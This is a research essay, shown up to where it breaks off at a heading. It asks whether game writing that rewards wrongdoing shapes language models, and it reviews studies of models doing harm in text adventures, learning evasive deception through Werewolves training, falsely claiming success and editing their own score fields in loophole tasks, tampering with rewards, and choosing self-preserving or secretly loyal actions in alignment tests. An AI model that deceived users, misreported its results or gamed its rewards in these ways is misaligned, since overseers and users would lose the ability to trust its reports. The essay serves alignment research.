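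Suppose instead that the player can either betray Wick or pick the lock, and earns ten points either way. The betrayal is then merely *unpunished*. Hendrycks and colleagues report that this is common in Infocom's games, and the vendor's cart in *Border Zone* is a typical case. This kind of scoring gives a learner no reason to betray Wick, but it doesn't correct a learner that already tends to, as GPT-2's suggestions show.

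If betraying Wick earns ten points and picking the lock earns five, the game rewards wrongdoing more than the alternative. This pattern most deserves to be called temptation, but it has the least evidence, because establishing it requires adding up the rewards on at least two routes through the same game. *BioShock* fits if ADAM is the only reward counted, and wrongdoing then earns about 8% more. Destroying the town in *Fallout 3* may be a clearer case, but that depends on everything the player would have received for saving it.

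## How much game writing is in training data, and what it says

A model trained only on text can learn what *BioShock* or *Zork I* rewards only if someone has written about it and a developer has kept that writing in the training data. Some developers publish their data, so we can estimate how much of it concerns games, but it is much harder to estimate how much of it treats wrongdoing as a good move.

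### About 3% of cleaned web text

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned web text with a tool called WebOrganizer. The tool assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. A large language model labelled about 100,000 pages, and the researchers trained small models on those labels to classify the rest.

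Games account for 3.0% of the tokens, about as much as crime and law (3.1%) and less than religion or social life (4.8% each). In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, 3.0% would be 15 billion.

The games label covers much more than interactive fiction, including board games and gambling. It also misses some relevant text, because WebOrganizer classifies literary writing by its subject. A book excerpt about a first date goes under social life, and a visual novel script about one presumably would too. The 15 billion tokens are therefore mostly writing about games, and a poor guide to how much text from the games themselves the corpus contains.

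The researchers' tables list topics and formats separately. Multiplying the two gives a rough split of the 15 billion tokens, if game pages come in the same formats as other pages:

| Format | Share of all web text | Game tokens in a 500-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 3.4 billion |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 1.7 billion |
| News articles | 9.0% | 1.4 billion |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 1.2 billion |
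| Tutorials and how-to guides | 3.6% | 0.5 billion |
| Knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia pages | 3.6% | 0.5 billion |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 0.4 billion |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.3 billion |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.3 billion |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 0.1 billion |

Treating topic and format as independent is reasonable as a first guess. Wettig and colleagues made the same assumption when choosing training data, and they measured the overlap between the two at about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means none. But the assumption fails for some pairs, such as software development and technical documentation. Games probably attract more guides and discussion than the average topic, so the table probably understates the amount of both.

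Forums, guides, knowledge articles, reviews and question pages total about 2.7 billion tokens, which is a fair estimate of playthrough discourse in such a corpus. Including every blog post about games would raise the estimate to about 6 billion.

### What filtering does to the amount

Developers usually run a quality filter on cleaned web text before training, scoring each page and keeping the best. The choice of filter changes the share of game text by a factor of nearly eight. FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, cuts the share to 0.6%, while DCLM-fasttext, which looks for text resembling a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, raises it to 4.7%.

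Newer figures fall within that range. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, counts 230 billion game tokens in DCLM, an open web corpus of about 5 trillion tokens. It uses WebOrganizer's topics, so any mistakes in those topics would affect both studies. It also combines DCLM with code, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, then adjusts the proportions to improve scores on standard tests, which reduces the share of games.

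| Training text | Share from web pages about games | Tokens in a 500-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text | 3.0% | 15 billion |
| The same, filtered by FineWeb-Edu | 0.6% | 3 billion |
| The same, filtered by DCLM-fasttext | 4.7% | 23.5 billion |
| The DCLM corpus | 4.6% | 23 billion |
| DCLM with code, papers and other sources | 3.7% | 18 billion |
| The same sources, in two mixes tuned for tests | 1.9% and 1.3% | 9 billion and 7 billion |

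Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), is larger still. Its main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. The developers sorted those pages by WebOrganizer's topics, but not by its formats, and gave much more weight to science and software, which leaves less room for games. If games make up 1.3% to 3.7% of the mix, as in *Olmix*, the model was trained on roughly 77 to 219 billion tokens about them.

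Filtering also changes the mix of game writing in training data. In unfiltered text, comment sections and forums are more than twice as common as tutorials. FineWeb-Edu reverses this, leaving 4.4% comments and 6.7% tutorials, while DCLM-fasttext roughly preserves the original balance.

A data mix can contain less game text overall but more game guides. When Wettig and colleagues tuned their data for a knowledge test and a common-sense test, the best mix roughly halved games, to 1.6%, but raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3%. Combining those proportions would triple the game guides in a 500-billion-token corpus, from about 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens, if enough such pages exist. Game discussion would fall from 1.2 billion to about 0.5 billion. Choosing a mix for test scores could therefore unintentionally reduce how often models read players' second thoughts about choices such as killing the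 Little Sisters.

*Olmo 3* filters out pages that are very short, very repetitive or contain too few letters, and a walkthrough that only lists compass directions could fail on all three counts. It also keeps only English web pages, so a Japanese visual novel can enter that part of the corpus only through translations and English writing about it. But it repeats its highest-rated pages up to seven times, which might favour a clear, well-organised guide over a rambling argument about whether to follow one.

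After the main stage, *Olmo 3* trains on another 100 billion tokens. About two thirds of these are mathematics, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning and instructions, and none of the listed sources is specifically about games. If later training partly overwrites earlier training, this stage would weaken whatever the model had learned from game text.

### Why 15 billion tokens may do less than 5 billion

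Game writing is common enough in training data to take seriously. In a controlled pretraining experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic text about AI systems, roughly 1% of the total. An ordinary web corpus of 500 billion tokens contains three times as much text about games. The FineWeb-Edu filter reduces that to 3 billion tokens, which is still more than half the amount Tice and colleagues added.

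But the same amount of text may not have the same effect. Researchers can write synthetic documents that all make the same point, whereas game writing includes chess openings, release dates and complaints about slow servers. One page that Dolma 3 labels as games, listed in *dolma3 300B sample shuffled*, begins "Path of Exile Currency – What is Poe Currency?" *Path of Exile* is an online role-playing game, and an explanation of its currency has little moral content. One page isn't enough to establish what is typical, but much of this text may be just as ordinary.

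We can roughly guess how much of it rewards wrongdoing. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the scoring actions in their Infocom walkthroughs were immoral. If 17.2% of the text in game tutorials described such actions, that would be about 93 million tokens, or less than 2% of the experiment's 5 billion. The same percentage of everything labelled games would be 2.6 billion tokens, or about half of the 5 billion. The second figure is surely too high, because most writing about games doesn't describe individual actions. The first leaves out blogs, wikis and forums, and both figures rely on a percentage from 1980s text adventures.

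Text about how AI systems behave also differs from game guides in its subject. It describes the kind of thing the model is told it is, while a *BioShock* guide describes a human character. The training data also contains a great deal of text that conflicts with the norms in game guides. Crime and law, religion, social life and literature together make up 17.6% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, nearly six times as much as games. Much of that writing is about guilt, loyalty and what happens to people who inform on their friends, though nobody has shown that it cancels out what a model learns from game guides.

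### What a walkthrough keeps

Leipzig University's *Game Walkthrough Corpus* is the largest collection built for studying this kind of writing. It has more than 140 million words and 940 million characters, averaging about 11,400 words per walkthrough. The texts come from five websites and are mostly in English and German. At four characters to a token, a common rule of thumb, the collection would be about 235 million tokens, or about 0.05% of a 500-billion-token corpus.

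According to the project's page, walkthroughs are convenient to study because they contain "exactly the information that is needed to complete the game" and leave out the many other ways that play could go.

The plainest walkthroughs are only lists of commands. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) uses walkthroughs from Jericho, the collection of text adventures described earlier, where typical entries are "north", "take lamp" and "open door". To find out where the player was after each step, the researchers had to run the commands through the game and add its replies. Doing the same for the invented prison scene would restore Wick's side of the story, which the bare command leaves out.

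Walkthroughs also omit the other choices. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (2021) notes that each walkthrough gives only the solution that earns the highest possible score. To learn what else could happen, the researchers had a program occasionally leave that route and try random commands. If informing on Wick earns points, a model trained only on the walkthrough will get an example of a player who informs and none of a player who refuses, even if the game would have let both finish.

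Guides written in sentences usually give reasons, but the reasons concern winning. One *BioShock* guide advises rescuing the first three Little Sisters to get a power, and another advises sparing Sander Cohen, at least in one part of the city, to get achievements. Both are sensible advice for a player. The second recommends mercy, but a reader would learn from it only that killing someone at the wrong time can forfeit a reward.

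A language model that sees a whole walkthrough page seems unlikely to read "kill the guard" as advice about real guards, even if the walkthrough drops the fictional frame. WebOrganizer's small models could usually identify a page's topic without seeing its web address. On pages where the large model had been confident, they agreed with it at least 86% of the time on every topic. A far larger language model should have no trouble recognising a walkthrough.

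Long walkthroughs are a more serious concern. *Olmo 3* processes 8,192 tokens at a time during its main training stage, and an average Leipzig walkthrough would be about 19,000 tokens, so it would be split into at least three pieces. Only the first would include the title. Later pieces would normally still mention levels, saved games or bosses, but a passage of plain commands about a prison might not.

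Word counts could help show how common rewarded wrongdoing is in such guides. The *Game Walkthrough Corpus (GWTC)* lists the words of each sentence in random order and gives the genre of many of the games. A researcher could count how often "steal" shares a sentence with "reward" and compare adventure games with other genres, but they couldn't tell "kill the guard" from "the guard will kill you".

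### What players say to each other

Forum writing can include what a guide omits. In a thread about Wick, one player might joke that he was a terrible smuggler anyway, another might ask whether it is too late to reload, and a third might call them both monsters. All three mention the betrayal and at least two know about the key, so a search for rewarded wrongdoing would find the thread as easily as the walkthrough. A model that learned to predict the whole thread would learn that people disagree about the act and that some regret it.

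The arguments over Tom Nook and the refusals and excuses in Lange's survey show that real players do talk like this. But those remarks come from social media and a survey of keen players, so they don't show how often regret appears in training data compared with jokes or advice.

Forums also contain plenty of plain advice. Someone who asks how to open the prison gate will often get the same answer a walkthrough gives, in the same flat tone. The larger volume of discussion in web text therefore doesn't mean that most of what a model is trained on about rewarded wrongdoing is critical of it. To find out, researchers would need to sample game pages, mark each passage in which a wrong act is rewarded, and record whether anyone objects. This would be practical because the text that Wettig and colleagues sorted is public, and it would be much more informative than another estimate of the total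 amount of game writing.

### What leading laboratories might add

These figures all come from open corpora. The leading laboratories don't publish what theirs contain, so outsiders have only indirect evidence. Wettig and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers at Meta reduced the kinds of web text they considered over-represented. They also cite researchers who inferred the broad mix of a private corpus from how a model splits text into tokens, but that method is probably too coarse to pick out walkthroughs.

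Game scripts are the largest gap. The text of a commercial visual novel is normally inside the game's files, so an ordinary web crawler can't reach it unless a fan has posted a transcript. Code collections don't obviously fill the gap. The collection used for *Olmo 3* covers fifteen programming languages, not including Infocom's ZIL. Dialogue stored inside a Python or JavaScript file could get in, but the collection favours code with educational value. A laboratory could also license scripts from publishers or extract them from games, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

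Video is the other unknown, because many walkthroughs are no longer written down. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests whether models can finish popular games such as *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*, measures progress against complete walkthroughs taken from YouTube. WebOrganizer has a format for audio transcripts, but it also covers podcasts and court hearings, so its 2.5% share doesn't show how much comes from games. If a laboratory does transcribe gaming videos, the text would depend on what the players say. A player talking through the prison scene might apologise to Wick out loud, while a silent recording would add little more than its title.

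## What models do when they play to win, and what carries over

A model can learn what other players did from walkthroughs, forum threads and videos. When it plays a game itself, researchers can count how often it does something wrong. If they also train it on its score, as in reinforcement learning, they can test whether it then behaves differently outside the game. Studies of behavior within games use text adventures and choice-based stories, but studies of carry-over use party games about deception, sales contests and exercises with deliberate loopholes, so their findings apply to interactive fiction only by analogy.

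### Progress and harm in 25 text adventures

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the 25 Infocom games that Hendrycks and colleagues had annotated. At each turn, the model read everything that had happened so far, wrote a short explanation and gave one command. The researchers told it to finish the game and what the maximum score was, but didn't ask it to behave well. A run ended when the model finished the game or after 500 steps. The model could return to any earlier step, much as a human player reloads a saved game.

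The researchers scored progress and harm separately. Progress was the percentage of necessary puzzles and events that the model had completed. They didn't use Infocom's own points because those often reward exploration instead of advancing the story. For harm, they added up the degrees of wrongdoing, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done, and averaged the totals over the 25 games. If a model kills somebody and then goes back a step, the killing presumably still counts toward its total.

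Each model played once without hints and once with Infocom's official hint booklets. These are some of the results:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
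| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 15.1% | 29.8% | 16.4 | 10.8 |

Hints helped all 22 models get further. Harm rose for 15 of them and fell for seven.

A model that gets further reaches more scenes in which the game requires or rewards wrongdoing, so its harm score can rise even if it is no more inclined to do wrong. Hints may also lead it to a harmful solution that it would otherwise have missed. The harm score for o3 fell, but only by 1.5, which could easily be chance with one run in each condition. If the drop is real, it might be because a model with hints has less reason to attack things at random.

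Longer runs suggest that getting further isn't the main cause of harm. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5, playing with hints, continue from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose only from 70.0% to 74.7%, but its harm rose from 21.8 to 34.7. Harm grew at nearly the same rate before and after step 500, roughly 4.4 and 4.3 points per 100 steps, although progress slowed from 14 percentage points per 100 steps to less than 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing without hints, gained 2.2 percentage points of progress in the extra steps, while its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Much of this harm looks like what a stuck player does. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

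The fairest comparison is between models that got equally far in the same number of steps. With hints, o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all made between 60% and 62% progress, but their harm scores were 17.2, 19.2, 25.6 and 31.4. Grok 4 did nearly twice as much harm as o3 to get about as far. The models may have done well in different games, but the games probably didn't require all of that extra harm. Betrayal isn't labeled separately in the annotations, so we can infer little from these scores about which model would have protected the smuggler Wick.

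All of these models are more than a year old, and published harm scores for newer ones are scarce. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports a risk index of six tests, including TextQuests harm, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest average. But the index also covers virology and overconfidence, among other subjects, so the average doesn't show how the model behaves in games. The newsletter describes the TextQuests test as measuring "intentionally harmful actions", but the annotations record what an action does, not why the model chose it. In 2026, Gerrits tested Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on *Zork I*, but recorded the game's score, which can't distinguish a harmless route from a harmful one.

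### Steering an agent at the moment of choice

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied ten choice-based games, including *Battlemage* and *Trials of the Thief-Taker*. These games are closer to visual novels than *Zork I* is, and their choices are labelled for deception, killing, theft and other wrongs. The researchers trained a separate agent to win points in each game. The agents are small programs that estimate the value of each option, so they are better evidence of which choices earn points than of how a chatbot behaves.

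The researchers then steered the agents without retraining them. At each choice, the method works like this:

1. The agent gives each option a probability, with higher probabilities for options that it expects to earn more points.
2. A second model, the classifier, estimates how likely each option is to involve a particular wrong, such as deception. It gives higher probabilities to options that seem free of it.
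3. The program combines the two sets of probabilities and chooses accordingly.

The formula for the last step is:

π(a) = (1 − α) × A(a) + α × C(a)

Here π(a) is the final probability of choosing option a, A(a) is the agent's probability and C(a) is the classifier's. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the classifier gets. Suppose the agent gives betraying Wick a probability of 90% and the classifier gives it 20%. With α at 0.5, the final probability is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55, or 55%. With α at 1, the final probability is the classifier's 20%.

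The next table shows points as a percentage of all available points, and wrongdoing on a scale where a player who chooses at random scores 100. Each steered agent avoided only one kind of wrongdoing, so the steered agents' figures for points and total wrongdoing are averages over several agents.

| Player | Points | All wrongdoing | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
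| Agent trained on points | 29.7% | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| The same, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| The same, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Agent trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 102 | 98 |

The agents trained on points committed 62% more wrongs than random players. The increase in the Infocom study was only about 14%, but that was relative to an untrained agent, not random play. The 62% figure has the same weakness as the TextQuests harm score, because it compares running totals and an agent that plays longer has more opportunities to do wrong. The results also varied so much between games that, for killing and deception, the standard deviation was about as large as the average or larger.

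Steering reduced the particular wrong it targeted. At α = 0.5, however, the agents lost about four fifths of their advantage in points over random play, and their total wrongdoing was no lower than a random player's. The total may have been that high partly because these games often let the player lie instead of killing. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, so an agent steered away from one may do more of the other.

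The artificial conscience, which works during training, gave a better trade-off between points and total wrongdoing than steering did. It kept 93% of the points and cut total wrongdoing by about 35%. Light steering, with α at 0.2, also brought wrongdoing down to 106, but left the agent with only 19.2% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues prefer steering because it needs no retraining and lets a developer choose which wrong to target, and their figures support that advantage.

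False alarms probably account for some of the lost points. The theft classifier caught about 98% of thefts, but its published scores imply that only about one in sixteen of the options it flagged involved theft. Even an agent that used the correct labels instead of a classifier killed about 30% as often as a random player, and the researchers note that some scenes offer no innocent option.

Steering can also make an agent behave worse. When the researchers reversed it on agents trained with a conscience, deception rose from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8. They present this as useful flexibility, but it also means anyone who controls the classifier can undo the earlier training.

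The study also included Llama 2, a language model from 2023, but it earned only 12.8% of the points, barely more than random play. Asking it to be a good and moral person lowered its wrongdoing score from 104 to 97. Neither result is strong evidence about current assistants, which are far more capable.

### Five chatbots in two story games

In *ChatGPT*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Micu (2026) tested chatbots on dilemmas from two commercial games. *Life is Strange Remastered* is about a student who can rewind time, and *Detroit: Become Human* is about androids. Micu described six choices from each game to ChatGPT, Claude, Falcon, Mistral Le Chat and Grok, and repeated each choice five times.

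Micu classed none of the models' most frequent answers as immoral. Only Falcon gave any such answers in individual trials, twice choosing to mock a bully called Victoria after an accident covered her in paint.

This is weak evidence that the models would resist temptation. Micu classed only two of the 26 options as immoral, and neither offered much of a reward. For example, if the player mocks Victoria, she responds with a threat. Micu also told the models in each prompt, before they chose, that they would have to explain why their choice was "the morally correct one". Micu assigned the moral labels and had Gemini check them, but acknowledged that Gemini might simply have been agreeing.

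A scene from *Detroit* shows why the labels matter. The player is negotiating for a girl's life when the hostage-taker orders them to leave a wounded police officer alone. Obeying raises the chance of saving the girl by six percentage points, and helping the officer lowers it by five. Four of the five models usually obeyed. Micu labels obeying as utilitarian because it helps save the girl, but another annotator might reasonably label it as abandoning a dying man for a better score. Micu told the models about a change in the odds only after they had chosen, so the result doesn't show that the reward persuaded them.

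### A model that learned to win at Werewolves

None of these studies tested whether playing a game changed how a model behaved elsewhere. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three games with hidden roles. In one, Werewolves, two players are secretly werewolves and four are villagers. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to execute one player. The werewolves need to hide who they are, while the villagers need to identify them and agree on a vote.

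The model first learned to imitate the turns of three stronger models in 292 games that those models had won. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and penalized it for losing. In this stage, the model played one seat, alongside frozen copies of the imitation-trained model and against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The 180 updates used 288 games each, about 52,000 in all. The researchers also continued to 240 updates to test the effect of longer training.

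They tested the model on three hidden-role games that it hadn't trained on, and on 290 dialogues in which it played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product. Another model played the human, and a judge classified the assistant's conduct as truthful, partly deceptive (concealing the problem or being evasive about it) or outright false.

| Stage | Wins in trained games | Wins in new games | Truthful | Partly deceptive | Outright false |
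|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The model's win rate rose from 33% to 81%, while the share of dialogues in which it told outright falsehoods fell from 62% to 40%. Most of that drop, from 62% to 47%, came from imitation, before the model had received any reward for winning.

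He and colleagues think imitation taught the model restraint. In the game Chameleon, for example, players who know a secret word must hint at it without giving it away. The model named the word in 90% of its speeches before imitation training and 28% after. But the winning turns it imitated came from stronger models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, so the small model may have picked up their general manner of speaking. Training another copy on the same models' losing turns would show whether the drop depended on imitating winning turns.

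Reinforcement learning reduced outright falsehoods further, from 46.6% to 30.8% by the last stage. Partial deception rose by slightly more, so the two kinds of deception together went from 73.8% of dialogues after imitation to 76.1% after 240 updates. The share of truthful dialogues didn't change significantly. As the model learned to win, it deceived people less through false statements and more through silence and evasion, without becoming more honest overall.

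Something similar happened inside the games. Players with hidden roles accused somebody they knew to be innocent in 22% of their speeches after imitation, 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. The false-statement figures exclude the game Undercover, where the hidden players have a different secret word from everyone else. After 180 updates, half of the hidden players' speeches in that game copied the other players' descriptions to blend in.

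He and colleagues point out that the record of a game can disprove a false factual claim but not an unfair accusation. Framing an innocent player to save yourself also resembles informing on Wick more than lying about a zip does. The dialogues had no equivalent of this framing, so we don't know whether the model would have blamed an innocent person outside the games.

Some better habits also carried over. Villagers shared what they knew more often and voted together. During reinforcement learning, the win rate of the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, rose from 40.8% to 57.2% against an unfamiliar opponent. The hidden players' win rate against that opponent stayed at 37.5%, although they had improved greatly against Gemma. The model's new ways of deceiving seem to have worked mainly on the opponent it had practised against.

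The improvement in new games was also fragile. It shrank between 180 and 240 updates. In a repeat of the main training, the second model won only 38.1% of the new games after 180 updates, slightly less than after imitation alone. The dialogue results come from one small model, so they need repeating before anyone treats them as a general effect of learning to win.

### Cheating that spread to new tasks

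Other experiments give more reason to worry. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study of four "vulnerability games", training tasks with loopholes. In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct. Because audits were rare, it learned to claim success whether or not it was right. In another, models that had not been told to cheat learned to change the field that held their score instead of solving the problem.

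These habits carried over to other tasks. A model that had learned one exploit generally did better at finding or using others, and a student model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. IBM Research gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. The tests looked for broadly similar exploits and did not measure whether the models treated people worse.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) cites two earlier studies that offer some evidence on that broader question. In 2024, Denison and colleagues found that models trained on easily discovered exploits could go on to tamper with their own rewards without having practised it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat in real training environments also did worse on safety tests and realistic tasks. This carry-over resembles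 emergent misalignment, except that the models learned from rewards rather than from bad examples.

An agent can carry a strategy over to new tasks even if training never changes the model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for a client's business in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent knew its own weaknesses, but the client saw only what the agents said. After a contest, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the researchers allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often. *Evolving Deception* reports that deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones on unfamiliar tasks too.

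There, the agent carried over a piece of written advice, much like a walkthrough it had written for itself. The agents already lied without a contest, and the revision mostly made their lying more successful. Even without explicit permission to deceive, all six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their single-round bids.

### Rules, rewards and tests

The rules may explain much of the difference between these results. In Werewolves, other players can compare a claim with the public record and vote against anyone they catch lying. In the self-grading task, audits were rare, and in the bidding contest, the client couldn't see the agents' real abilities, so a plain lie was riskier in Werewolves. All three results fit the idea that a model learns whichever kind of deception is likely to succeed, though none of the studies tested this by changing only the chance of getting caught.

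If that is right, text adventures and visual novels may be more like the rarely audited task than like Werewolves. A character notices a lie only if the writer has scripted that. If the player tells Wick that the warden has left and then hands Wick over, he can't warn anyone unless the script lets him. A model trained on the game's score could learn that lying to characters is safe because the writer didn't have time to write their suspicions.

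The rewards differ too. Everyone playing Werewolves expects deception, whereas a model that edits its own score defeats the purpose of the task. The earlier finding about user-requested insecure code suggests that this difference matters. Betraying Wick is a legal move, so interactive fiction is closer to Werewolves here. But legal moves aren't necessarily harmless to learn from. The model from He and colleagues became more evasive in ordinary dialogues, even though everything it did in its games was within the rules.

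The result also depends on which kinds of deception are counted. If He and colleagues had counted only outright falsehoods, winning would have seemed to improve the model. If they had counted all deception together, they would have found little change after imitation. The starting point matters too, because a model that tells outright falsehoods in 62% of dialogues has plenty of room to improve, while an assistant that almost never tells them can only stay about the same or get worse.

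Small changes to the setting can reverse a result. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models to please simulated users, half of whom responded well to harmful encouragement or flattery. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a therapist or life coach (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81). The researchers attributed the reversal partly to the role and partly to the clues the model could use to identify exploitable users.

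They also checked whether existing safety scores could predict which models would learn to exploit people. One score came from the choice-based games that Mujtaba and colleagues used. Its correlations with later exploitation ranged from −0.28 to +0.13, and none was statistically significant. Eleven models are too few to rule out a modest link, but developers shouldn't assume that a model that behaves well in a story game will resist learning to exploit people if it is later rewarded for doing so.

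## Whether reading about wrongdoing changes how a model behaves

A model that learns to predict a walkthrough isn't rewarded for the betrayals in it, so any bad effect would have to come from the text alone. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with game writing and one without, and compare how they treat people. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest studies added text about AI systems to a model's training data, looked for the web pages behind a model's bad behaviour, or trained models on the answers of an evil character.

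*Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that long, dark stories in a prompt lowered several models' scores on a test of moral judgement, but a prompt doesn't change the model itself.

### Four models that read different things about AI

The most carefully controlled experiment comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Every model read about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better material in a stage called midtraining. Only the text about AI differed:

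- The ordinary model read the web text as it was.
- The filtered model read the same text without pages about AI or about menacing non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main web text, and the researchers filled the gap with repeated pages on other subjects.
- The third model read the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs do wrong.
- The fourth read the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs face the same situations and behave well.

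The synthetic documents imitated news articles, research papers, lectures, film summaries and science fiction. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of them, including thousands for each situation.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The wrong action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't described.

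The table shows how often each model chose the wrong action, before and after post-training. It includes a fifth model, which was trained on bad examples only during midtraining. The post-training figures come from tests that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Main questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
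|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples late only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

On the main questions, before post-training, the ordinary model chose the wrong action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the one with bad examples 51%, and the one with good examples 9%. A model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so the 45% and 51% may result from confusion as much as from a bad disposition, while the 9% is much too low to result from guessing.

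The best evidence that ordinary human writing about AI can make a model behave worse comes from filtering that writing out of the training data. The filtered model knew less about AI, but that alone should have made it guess more, moving its results towards 50%. They moved away from 50% instead, on both the main and the held-out questions.

### Bad examples, early and late

Bad examples throughout training had much weaker effects than good ones. On held-out questions, the model trained on bad examples and the ordinary model both chose wrongly 40% of the time. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples chose wrongly 21% of the time on the main questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

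Tice and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the earlier research on 4chan text, in which models that had read more abuse were easier to steer away from it. That is plausible, but they can't explain why the model's rate of wrong choices fell sharply early in midtraining, even though it was still reading the same proportion of bad examples. They could afford only one training run for each mix of text, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

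Bad examples introduced late in training did lasting harm. The model trained on them only in midtraining saw about a tenth as many, yet it chose wrongly on 67% of the main questions and 60% of the held-out ones. After post-training, it still did worse than the ordinary model on both sets. Another model, trained on the bad examples in an extra stage at the very end, chose wrongly on 73.5% of the main questions before post-training.

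Most game writing enters training with ordinary web pages, which developers use mainly in the long first stage, so the milder result is probably the better guide to its effects. A developer who added a collection of game scripts near the end of training would have more reason to worry.

The bigger obstacle to applying this research to games is that every synthetic document was about an AI, while the player who hands over the smuggler Wick is human.

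A few games are exceptions. In *Detroit: Become Human* the player controls androids, so a guide to its endings describes what artificial beings do and what they get for it. The filter might well have caught pages that described the androids as dangerous. If this experiment applies directly to any game writing, it applies to guides like these.

Even the good examples had a fairly narrow effect. They lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed their scores on a test of ordinary personality traits, such as extraversion. The documents often described an AI that considered the wrong action and then rejected it. The researchers think this may explain why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Unlike a plain walkthrough, a forum post by a player who couldn't bring herself to betray Wick includes that moment of refusal.

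### Stories taught the models less

Tice and colleagues also added about 880 million tokens of rewritten public-domain novels to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. In another attempt, they used nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special marker. Neither set of stories improved the models nearly as much as the direct descriptions of AI behaviour.

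The researchers offer two explanations. Much of a story's text describes scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not connect kindness in a low-stakes adventure with a decision about its own shutdown. If models learn bad conduct the same way, one betrayal in a long visual novel would teach a model less than a short article about an AI that betrayed someone.

The marker stories may have had some effect. When the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories, it chose wrongly less often than the ordinary model. But it had also read filtered web text, which could account for the improvement. The test doesn't show whether a model learns more from a character when told that it is that character. That question matters for text adventures because they address the reader as the character.

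### The "toxic persona" feature

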